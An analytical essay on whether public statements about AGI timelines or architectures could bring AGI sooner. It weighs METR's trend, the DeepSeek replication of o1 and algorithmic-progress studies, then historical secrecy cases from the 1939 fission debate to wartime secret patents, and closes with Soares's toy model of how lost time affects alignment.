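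Among forecasts that don't name an architecture, METR's is about as strong a test as there could be of whether a public statement can bring AGI sooner. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and then found the length of task that each AI model completed half the time. For the best models this was around 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR calculated that if the trend held, AI systems would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. An investor could understand METR's graph of the trend in a few seconds.

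West gave several reasons for being less worried than before:

- He had met very few people who sincerely believed that AI companies might soon be able to impose a worldwide dictatorship and weren't frightened by it. Investors who called timelines short usually meant that AI companies would multiply their revenue a hundredfold.
- Venture capitalists who believed in that kind of growth wanted to fund start-ups that build products on top of other companies' language models. Almost none of them had enough money to invest in the big labs.
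- Anyone can buy publicly traded shares, but he noticed no jump in Nvidia's price when the paper came out.

In his experience, getting people to take short timelines seriously was "very close to synonymous" with getting them to care about AI risk.

West thought the people who contacted him were probably not typical of his readers, since an investor who quietly bought shares had no reason to write. He guessed that Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, probably thinks he has better information than METR could publish, though in that case the paper wouldn't influence him much either. West also allowed that funding start-ups could shorten timelines in some way. One route is that start-ups pay the big labs for access to their models, and the labs can spend the revenue on larger ones.

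The share price is weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia's shares often move by two or three percent in a day, so someone glancing at a chart would not have noticed a rise of half a percent, even though that was worth more than ten billion dollars at the time. To detect an effect of that size, an economist would compare the share's movement in a short window around publication with the movement expected from the rest of the market, and would repeat this for many forecasts so that unrelated news averaged out. Even a clear jump would not directly speed up AI development. Someone who buys an existing Nvidia share pays the seller, not an AI lab, although a high share price does make it easier for a company to raise money later.

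West was writing only a few weeks after publication, when a share price could have reacted but nobody would have had time to found a company or reorganise a laboratory. His testimony is mostly about investors. The paper also reported to developers that models did worse on "messier" tasks, which are closer to real work, and it gave them a simple number to improve. The team kept most of the tasks private to reduce the chance that AI systems would train on them, but a company could still make longer tasks a goal. Evidence of this, such as an internal target in METR's units, would differ from evidence of an investor's reaction.

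West's experience is reassuring about the odds the researcher gives in her draft and any measurements she has made, but it is much less relevant to her description of X.

### What an official does with a date

In the same discussion, a commenter called tlevin wrote that work giving AI forecasts an empirical basis had already been very useful for drawing attention to AGI and its risks, including within governments. Tlevin named no officials or decisions, so the comment is testimony that the work drew attention, not that it changed any decisions. Officials who pay attention to AGI might regulate it or try to get it first.

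Elmore's complaint about forecasts helps explain why a public statement could either bring AGI sooner or delay it. She said that many forecasts establish that superintelligence is coming, then leave the audience to work out what this means for them and what they should do. A minister who is given only a date will work that out from whatever the ministry already cares about, such as a rival country.

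Two widely discussed forecasts leave less for the reader to infer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also describes a race between the two countries, but in one of its endings the race leads to human extinction. Elmore exempted *AI 2027* from her criticism, citing it as a forecast that can be useful for outreach. A minister who read either forecast could expect AGI at about the same time, but the two give very different advice about racing.

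We therefore couldn't tell whether one of them had sped anything up just from knowing that an official had read it. It would help more to know what the official then asked for, since an official could cite the same page to request safety tests or subsidised data centres. What the official believed beforehand matters too. Tlevin pointed out that forecasting models sometimes imply *longer* timelines than the mood at AI companies and at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, so an official who had been listening to the companies could feel less urgency after reading a careful forecast.

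## Estimating how much sooner one statement would bring it

The researcher with the draft needs at least a rough idea of how much time is at stake. One way to get a number is to split the effect of a statement into four parts and multiply them:

*expected speed-up = chance that the idea is right and important × chance that a capable team notices it × chance that the team acts only because of the statement × months gained if it does*

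The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the inputs. Each chance applies only when the earlier conditions hold, so the chance of being noticed is the chance that a team notices the idea if it is right. The table gives guesses for two people who each publish an argument for some architecture.

| | Unknown blogger | Famous laboratory scientist | Scientist ÷ blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
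| Idea is right and important | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 |
| A capable team notices it | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| The team acts only because of the statement | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Months gained if it does | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Expected speed-up | 0.012 months, about nine hours | 0.97 months, about one month | 81 |

Both results are averages over possible outcomes, not predictions of what will happen. The blogger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by a year and otherwise has no effect, which averages out to about nine hours. The scientist has about a 1 in 12 chance of bringing it forward by a year, which averages out to a month. How much nine hours or a month matters depends on how much each day matters, which is a separate question.

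The largest part of the gap between them comes from the scientist's better chance of being right. Fame also helps, but only up to a point, because the chance of being noticed can't exceed 1. The chance of being right and the chance of changing a decision could each be a hundred times smaller than the guesses above, and the time gained could be anything from zero to several years.

If the blogger's four guesses are all three times too low, the true answer is about a month, the same as the scientist's. If they are all three times too high, it is under seven minutes. Independent errors of about that size would usually cancel in part, so a typical range would be one hour to a little over three days. The formula can therefore distinguish a blogger from a famous scientist, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the blogger should expect two hours or two days.

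The estimate also leaves out the time a team wastes on a wrong idea. A thousand bloggers who each shortened the timeline by nine hours would shorten it by about a year in total, but only if each had a different idea.

### Whether someone else would have found it

The chance that a team acts only because of the statement depends heavily on how soon the team would have got the idea elsewhere. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people usually overrate how much such ideas depend on any one source. One of his examples was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has a language model write out intermediate steps before answering. He claimed that the trick appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and that people at OpenAI had discussed it before training the model.

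The dates roughly fit. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, early users discovered the trick in July 2020. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication problems, but users could get it to solve them by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

The independence of these discoveries is harder to confirm. Gwern credits the discovery to users of OpenAI's API and the text game AI Dungeon 2, and adds that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely, so some of them may have learned it from each other. He says the research group EleutherAI and several academic groups rediscovered it later. The only evidence for the discussions inside OpenAI is Christiano's account, though he had worked there and was in a good position to know.

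Academic researchers took much longer than the enthusiasts. Andy Matuschak points out in his notes on *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that 19 months passed between the GPT-3 paper and the paper that gave the method its name. By then, the method raised the share of problems that one of Google's models solved in a set of school maths problems from 18% to 57%.

Christiano attributed the delay to two causes: few people had access to GPT-3, and the trick didn't yet work very well. If he is right, a blogger who described the trick in August 2020 would have changed almost nothing, because the people most likely to read the post already knew about it. A famous scientist might have got the wider field to try it a year earlier, although the models available then benefited less from it.

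Chain-of-thought prompting was also unusually easy to find, since anyone with access to the model could discover it by trying different prompts. A mistake in how developers scaled their models was much harder to find. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more training text, and it gave too little to the text. Nobody published the correction, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it, until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, suggests that it took this long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. Even if a blogger had written that the rule might be wrong, only a company with a great deal of computation could have tested it.

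Both examples are ideas that somebody eventually found. An idea that everyone has missed can't appear in a list of rediscoveries, so the list makes rediscovery look more certain than it is. Wartime and patent secrecy provide a better test, because in those cases somebody held back an idea that was already known.

### What an idea is worth in months

If the blogger's post does change a team's plans, the time gained depends on whether progress toward AGI is limited by ideas or by computation. Several groups have tried to measure how much each has contributed to language models.

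By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed to do equally well. Most components made a difference of less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, made a difference of a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

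The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. When they extended this trend to the training runs of 2023, they got a total gain of about 3,360 times. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes made up 88% of the total.

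In the same work, the team cites an estimate that the computation used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, which lets us roughly estimate the months gained. If AGI needs a fixed amount of computation with today's methods, an idea that makes training *k* times more efficient saves as much time as it takes for computation to grow *k*-fold, which is 12 × log *k* / log 4.1 months. The table applies this to the two big changes and to three sizes of improvement that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described.

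| Improvement | Efficiency gain | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent at every leading company (Amodei) | 1.2× | 1.5 |
| Medium, found sometimes (Amodei) | 2× | 6 |
| Chinchilla correction (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.7× | 11 |
| Very large, found once in a while (Amodei) | 10× | 20 |
| LSTM to transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 352× | 50 |

The 12 months in the two worked cases therefore correspond to an idea slightly better than the Chinchilla correction. The blogger's estimate of nine hours would fall to a little over one hour if the idea were of the small, frequent kind, and rise to about a day and a half if it were as important as the transformer.

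These figures are probably too high for most ideas, because the calculation assumes that nobody would otherwise have found the idea before AGI arrived. Suppose a post leads developers to adopt an idea in 2027 instead of 2029, and AGI would otherwise come in 2035. Developers would have had the idea for years by 2035 either way, so the post brings AGI forward only through whatever people built on the idea, or invested because of it, during the two extra years.

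Other improvements also reduce the time each idea saves. Anson Ho guesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better algorithms and data together cut the computation needed about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If that progress adds to the growth in computation, AGI approaches faster anyway, and every figure in the last column shrinks by about 60%.

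Ho also doubts how reliable the transformer result is, because the largest experiment behind it used about 100,000 times less computation than the training runs to which the team applied the trend. He also notes that AI systems improved in the most recent year without much growth in training computation, which better data seems to explain more easily than big ideas whose value grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, so their count of important ideas may miss recent ones.

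Studies of more recent models still suggest that computation is the main limit for the leaders. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a regression to separate the effect of training computation from the effects of release date and developer. For the best models, computation explained 80% to 90% of performance on a broad multiple-choice test. Training computation at the frontier had grown about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field were worth a factor of 7.5.

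Technique mattered much more below the frontier, where the major developers cut the computation needed to reach a modest fixed score by a factor of 50. A published technique would therefore tend to help a small company catch up more than it would help the leader reach AGI. Ideas are still necessary even when a regression attributes the gains to computation, because the same computation spent on LSTMs would have achieved far less.

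Even among the ideas, architecture may not have contributed most. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Legg, and his co-author Han trained small models on every combination of published model designs and public training data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times more efficient over that period, against 3.7 times for better designs. They warn that good design mostly helps by making very large training runs possible, which their small runs couldn't measure. Still, someone who knows a better way to filter web pages may have as much to reveal as someone with a new architecture, and is much less likely to worry about revealing it.

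### How fast a team can follow a hint

The best recent case of a laboratory revealing a direction began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to teach the model to use a chain of thought productively. Its graphs showed accuracy rising smoothly both with more of this training and with more time to think. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model.

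OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training data. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. Outsiders had to guess at the method, and *o1 a technical primer* explored four hypotheses. In the six-part list of things the researcher could publish, the announcement counts as strong support for a known approach, with a working product as evidence.

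On 20 November, just under ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of its own reasoning model. DeepSeek claimed that the model matched the preview version of o1 on two mathematics benchmarks, and published its own graph of scores rising with the length of the model's thinking.

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, describes the method. The team took a language model it had already trained and gave it problems with checkable answers, without showing it how to reason. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A simple program rewarded correct answers in the right format, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The model's accuracy on the olympiad exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

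DeepSeek credits the main finding, that rewards for correct answers are enough to produce long chains of reasoning, to two members of its own team, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo. The training algorithm also came from DeepSeek. Their colleague Junxiao Song proposed it, and the company published it in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

DeepSeek's work may not have been fully independent of OpenAI's. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them on purpose. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* raises the possibility that such text is part of why the underlying model guessed well enough for the rewards to work. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face said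 he couldn't be 100% sure DeepSeek had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories' attempts to replicate the model suggested to him that the recipe probably works without them.

The DeepSeek case is evidence that a capable team can match a demonstrated result within a few months of learning the general direction. But the ten weeks are not a measure of how much time OpenAI's announcement saved DeepSeek. DeepSeek already had the algorithm and may have been close to the result, in which case the announcement saved it very little time. Or the graphs may have persuaded it to put far more computation into a side project, which could have saved it a year.

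Others followed even faster once DeepSeek published a recipe. By 6 February 2025, Fortune (2025) had reported that several groups were trying to reproduce the model, and Tunstall expected an "explosion" of data and insights within months. Both examples are upper limits on the effect of the researcher's draft, because she has only an argument, while OpenAI had a product and DeepSeek had code and results.

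### What the laboratories leave for an outsider to reveal

AI companies now publish much of what an outsider might hesitate to state. OpenAI said publicly in 2024 that reinforcement learning on reasoning improves with scale. In October 2025 it announced a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it still held to that target in September 2026. A blogger who writes that AI may soon do AI research, and gives a date, adds practically nothing to what competitors and investors have already heard from OpenAI.

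The companies say much less about how they do things. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their computation as others, so unpublished methods probably matter. Outsiders usually don't know these methods. If an outsider guessed one correctly in public, its owner would learn nothing, but rivals could use the guess to catch up. AGI would arrive sooner only if a rival then overtook the leader or pushed it to hurry.

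This leaves a few things that an outsider could reveal to everyone, such as an approach that no company is trying, or an experiment that makes a neglected approach look much better than expected. Automated research could raise or lower the odds that revealing these makes a difference, too. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by running tests. A company with automated researchers would be more likely to find the blogger's idea without help, but it could also read every blog post and test the promising ones with little effort, so it would be more likely to notice the blogger.

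### More than one horse

In the 2021 thread, the participant who saw little danger in discussing the scaling hypothesis said that the horse had left the barn. Somebody replied, "There could be more than one horse." Even if everyone already knows about scaling language models, some other route to AGI may still have hardly any advocates.

The reply matters because nearly all the reassuring evidence above concerns language models, a field with thousands of researchers and enormous budgets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts that a different kind of AI will eventually replace language models. This AI would not depend on training data for its abilities, and an efficient version would need very little computation to get from a blank start to AGI. The writer, who admits to having no experience training language models, states this expectation without trying to prove it there.

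If something like that is possible, the blogger's numbers change. The chance that any particular proposal is right should be lower, perhaps 0.01, since most unpopular approaches are unpopular for good reasons. But with few people looking, a team that takes up the idea is more likely to do so only because of the post, and the idea might otherwise go untried for much longer. The expected speed-up is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 months = 0.06 months, or almost two days. The chance of any effect is still one in 1,000, but the effect would be a speed-up of five years instead of one.

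The 0.2 and the 0.5 may be too high. A company that earns billions from language models has little reason to drop them because of a blog post, and a team that does try the idea still has to make it work. But if the approach needed very little computation, a university group or a few hobbyists would count as a capable team, and the post would reach many more groups like these than heads of research at large companies.

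## Checking the estimate against past secrecy

The guesses behind the blogger's estimate of nine hours are hard to check against AI itself, because nobody knows which ideas people have kept to themselves. Nuclear physicists argued in 1939 about whether to keep their ideas secret, and many of their letters survive. During the Second World War, the American government also kept thousands of inventions secret and then released most of them together, which later let an economist measure the secrecy's effects.

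### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reports that Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering. He had the right idea but no working method, which is roughly the position of the researcher with the draft.

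In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, the process could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming it was real and taking precautions.

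On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject and that he would send a cable if they agreed to. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable arrived for weeks, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

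The Columbia physicists had independently made the same finding and had just agreed to delay their own papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

Szilard's friends then came surprisingly close to an agreement. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along with it. The French were the main group that had not joined.

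Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought privately circulated papers would leak. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* gives a blunter version of the French reply, that everybody would know soon anyway.

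In April 1939 the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons, and the Americans published too. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg separately wrote to the German authorities about the possible uses of uranium. The timing suggests the French paper prompted them. Such letters are the kind of evidence to look for when checking whether a publication made a government act sooner.

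Joliot was right that others were close to his result, since Columbia reached it within weeks. But he and Fermi, two of the best-informed physicists in the world, both thought that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, and Weart found that only their two groups were doing this kind of experiment. If both had kept quiet, the secret might have lasted longer than either expected. Someone who publishes because "others must be about to find this" may be overestimating the competition in the same way.

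### The graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. By early 1940 the American work had a little government money, beginning with a transfer of $6,000 from the Army and Navy for materials, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

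That spring Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low figure. Szilard again asked them to keep the result secret, and this time George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, decided that they should not publish.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project concentrated on heavy water and never built a working reactor. According to a widely repeated account, Bothe made a mistake that the American paper would have exposed, so withholding one measurement kept Germany from using a cheap and effective moderator. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, blamed Bothe's experiment after the war.

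*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes that Bothe's mistake mattered. Physicists on both sides calculated absorption from how far neutrons travelled through a block and how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Both sides used a scattering figure that was about a fifth too low, so both overestimated absorption. The table shows the wartime and corrected results in millibarns, where lower is better.

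| Material | Wartime result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite (Siemens) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| American graphite from an unusually pure coke (Speer) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| The same kind of coke, heated further (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | | 3.2 |

A German theorist had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8. Even with the correction, the Siemens graphite was almost at that limit, and a reactor made of it would have been impractically large. Boron in the graphite caused the problem, because it absorbs neutrons very strongly and heating does not remove it.

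The Americans got their better graphite by finding a Pennsylvania oil company whose coke contained very little boron and giving the order the highest priority in the war economy. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany was reasonable to give up on graphite.

Their argument is about German materials, but it also weakens the popular story about American secrecy. Fermi's figure for carbon's neutron absorption in April 1940 was 3.0, while Bothe's was 7.5. A German reader of both would have suspected that something in Bothe's graphite was absorbing the neutrons. But only about three months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found that it was boron. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurities but still rejected carbon because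 it thought a purer product was practically impossible to make.

Publication could still have mattered if it had led the Germans to look for purer graphite in 1940, before their shortages got worse. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that the manager was thinking of a heat treatment, which would not have removed the boron.

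So the best-known example of a secret that held back a rival is weak evidence that secrecy has a large effect. It does show that a useful direction can be of little use to someone who lacks the materials to pursue it. A hint about the Chinchilla correction would also have been useless to a developer without much computation.

### What silence told Flerov

By the second half of 1940 American physicists were withholding most of their work on fission. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed their silence. Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves, and he expected foreign physicists to respond. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went through the foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh and found no response, and practically nothing else about fission. The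 leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded from this that they were working in secret on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Flerov's inference was correct, but it may not have made much difference. Soviet intelligence had been receiving secret British reports about a bomb since the autumn of 1941, and it is unclear whether Stalin ever read Flerov's letter. In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume. Although his letter is good evidence that an outsider can learn from silence, it does little to show that silence started the Soviet programme.

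Flerov could learn from the silence because many people had been publishing frequently and all stopped at once. An unknown blogger who deletes a draft leaves no such gap. If a dozen prominent researchers all stopped discussing one approach within a few months, a careful reader might notice and could learn which approach to look at. Silence is also less informative when everyone expects it. AI companies already hide many of their methods, as OpenAI did with o1's, so an outsider can't infer much from one more unexplained method.

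Flerov learned that capable people took the bomb seriously, but not how to build one. For a government deciding whether to join a race, the first fact may matter more.

### A hidden purpose that wasn't there

In the 2019 debate about secret timelines, someone offered the Space Shuttle as an example of how a strategy can reveal technical facts. The United States justified the Shuttle as a way to save money, but the figures didn't support this. Soviet planners assumed the Americans were rational, inferred that the Shuttle must have a secret use, and built a copy to be ready when that use was revealed.

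Space historians support much of this. *Energiya-Buran* (2007), by Bart Hendrickx and Bert Vis, describes Soviet officials who did not believe the economic case for the Shuttle and worried about its ability to return about 15 tons from orbit. They suspected that the Americans wanted to test laser weapons in space and bring them back to Earth for adjustment. They also feared that a Shuttle could dive into the atmosphere and bomb Moscow.

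The inference about a hidden purpose was one reason for the Soviet shuttle, probably an important one, but the example leaves out others. The American Shuttle did have military purposes, and not all of them were secret. The US Air Force had influenced its size and wing shape, partly so that it could carry large reconnaissance satellites and return to its launch site after a single polar orbit. Soviet leaders also wanted to match American capabilities in general, whatever their purpose.

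The Soviet shuttle Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, and nobody ever found a use for it that justified the expense. Officials had guessed wrongly from public figures that didn't fit the public explanation, whereas Flerov, an outsider, had guessed correctly from missing papers. If an organisation announces a short timeline but keeps its reasons secret, a foreign ministry might make a mistake like the officials', assuming the organisation has much stronger evidence than it does and funding a race on that basis.

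### Thousands of secret patents

One case can't show how often secrecy delays anything, but Daniel Gross (2022) studied many more in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. From 1940 the US patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and by June 1945 it had issued 11,182 such orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. Nearly all the orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years, and one from 1945 for only a few months.

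Gross identified 6,353 secret applications that later became patents, and measured their influence by whether later patents cited them. Because officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, he compared secret patents with non-secret ones of the same technical class and year, then tested whether the gap between them was different for inventions that had been secret longer.

For firms outside the government's main wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and faded after that. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Other inventors did eventually use the ideas.

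Secrecy also seems to have kept the ideas out of public view. Gross followed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Stems from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. Almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, compared with about a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy.

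Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to inventions by the government's own research contractors, possibly because the contractors could get permission to share secret work with each other. If so, secrecy mainly slowed people without access to the work. An AI developer that keeps a method internal may likewise slow its competitors without slowing itself.

### Publishing sooner

The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 provides the opposite experiment, because it made patent applications public sooner. Before the act, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after filing. The act required publication after 18 months for most applications filed from 29 November 2000. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 American applications with their European "twins",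 applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office, which had always published after 18 months.

After the act, the American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years than the comparison with their twins would predict. They also reached their first, third, fifth and seventh citations 25% to 29% sooner. The paper put the change in publication time at about two years, which Hegde and colleagues revised to about one and a half in the version published in 2023. *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, by Baruffaldi and Simeth, compared applications filed just before and after the law took effect and also found more citations.

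The twins make this result especially relevant to an attention hazard, because the European office had already published these inventions and anyone in America could have read them. Publishing them again where American inventors were used to looking still increased their use. A blog post about an old paper might similarly increase the use of its ideas.

Citations are only a proxy for use, but there is also some evidence about business decisions. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that biomedical licensing deals happened about 10 months sooner, on average, after the act. Hegde and colleagues also found that firms whose patents were published about 16 months earlier raised their research spending by 4%.

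Very similar patents became less similar after the act, which suggests that inventors used some of the extra information to avoid repeating each other's work. Similarly, a developer who reads that a rival has already tried an approach may move on to something else.

### When a war stopped the journals

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) covers the largest interruption in these studies, which began in 1914. The First World War, and a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies that lasted until 1926, divided the world's scientists into two camps. Harvard library stamps show that a German chemistry journal that used to arrive 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917. The share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp, relative to work from home, fell by about 85%. Citations to older enemy work did not fall in the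 same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new papers rather than refusing to cite them.

The team followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared fields that had depended on the enemy's best research with those that had depended on research from home. After 1914, the output of American biochemists, who had relied heavily on German research, fell by 33% relative to that of American biologists, who had not. The loss was about twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of papers as for those who had depended on the top 3%.

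War disrupts research in many other ways. The result held when the team accounted for deaths in each country and when it left out chemists, who did the most weapons work, but some other wartime problem may still have hit the same fields hardest. Conferences and personal contacts also largely stopped, so the 33% is not the effect of missing papers alone.

Gross's results are hard to reconcile with the finding about the top 1%. He found that secrecy reduced a patent's chance of getting one or two citations, but he detected no effect on its chance of getting many. One explanation is that inventors eventually find a very good idea even if it is kept secret, but scientists who had to do without it lose several years. Delaying the best ideas could then do the most harm at first, yet have the least visible effect in the long run.

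### From a patent to an opinion

The patent studies make the 12 months in the blogger's and the scientist's estimates look reasonable, at least for a finished invention. If the next inventor would otherwise build on an invention after four years, a reduction of 25% to 29% saves 12 to 14 months. But this saving is in the time until the next invention, and much of it could disappear before AGI arrives.

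A patent must also explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and professional examiners search patents by subject. An opinion that X will work has neither advantage, so all three chances in the estimate should be lower than for a patent. The studies therefore give no reason to raise the blogger's nine hours.

The studies also measured secrecy on a scale no individual can produce. The patent office could threaten an inventor with two years in prison, and the war cut scientists off from whole countries. Szilard could rely only on letters and friends, and his effort failed because one laboratory would not cooperate. A single researcher can keep an idea secret only while nobody else who has it wants to publish.

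One episode from 1940 does resemble the researcher's draft. In late May, the Princeton physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a copy of his letter to the *Physical Review*, "Atomic energy from U238." Most uranium is U-238, which can't be used as bomb material by itself. Turner had worked out on paper that a reactor could turn it into a new element that might split as easily as the rare kind of uranium. He thought this was wild speculation but wondered whether to withhold it. Szilard advised him to wait, and the letter stayed out of print until after the war. The new element was plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb.

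Turner had a direction and an argument, and he was right. In July 1940, about two months after he wrote to Szilard, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed much the same route to the German army in a secret report. Weizsäcker had the wrong element, the one just before plutonium in the periodic table, but he too saw that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into an explosive. Turner's silence therefore kept the general idea from the Germans for perhaps two months. The delay probably made no difference to them, because they never got a reactor to work.

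## Weighing the time lost

Louis Turner could not have known that any delay his silence caused Germany would make no difference. The value of time lost to a public statement about AGI is just as hard to know in advance. A day matters a great deal if alignment researchers would otherwise finish one day too late, but not at all if they have already finished or are so far behind that no plausible delay would be enough. Its value also depends on when it is lost and whether progress slows down later to make up for it.

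### Work that more people can't speed up

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI explains why he considers losing time very harmful. He is responding to people who defend their capabilities research by saying that it helps alignment even more. In his example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, for example with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that take 25 years each, and adding people doesn't speed them up. If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. If somebody brings AGI forward by two years, they fail, even if the same act also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

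In this toy model, the researchers still succeed if AGI arrives six months sooner, but fail if it arrives two years sooner. If AGI is instead 40 years away, losing two years does no harm, and if it is ten years away, they fail regardless.

Since nobody knows which case is real, it makes more sense to consider a range of dates. Suppose alignment researchers could finish at any time from 15 years before AGI to 15 years after it, with every date equally likely. Each day that AGI comes sooner then lowers the chance of finishing in time by about one in 11,000. The unknown blogger's nine hours lower it by about one in 29,000, and the famous scientist's month lowers it by about one in 370. If failure would kill all eight billion people alive, a one in 29,000 chance of failure means about 270,000 expected deaths. Someone who accepts these assumptions can't dismiss nine hours as trivial, but would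 also have to publish a post that brought AGI nine hours closer if it raised the chance of success by one in 20,000.

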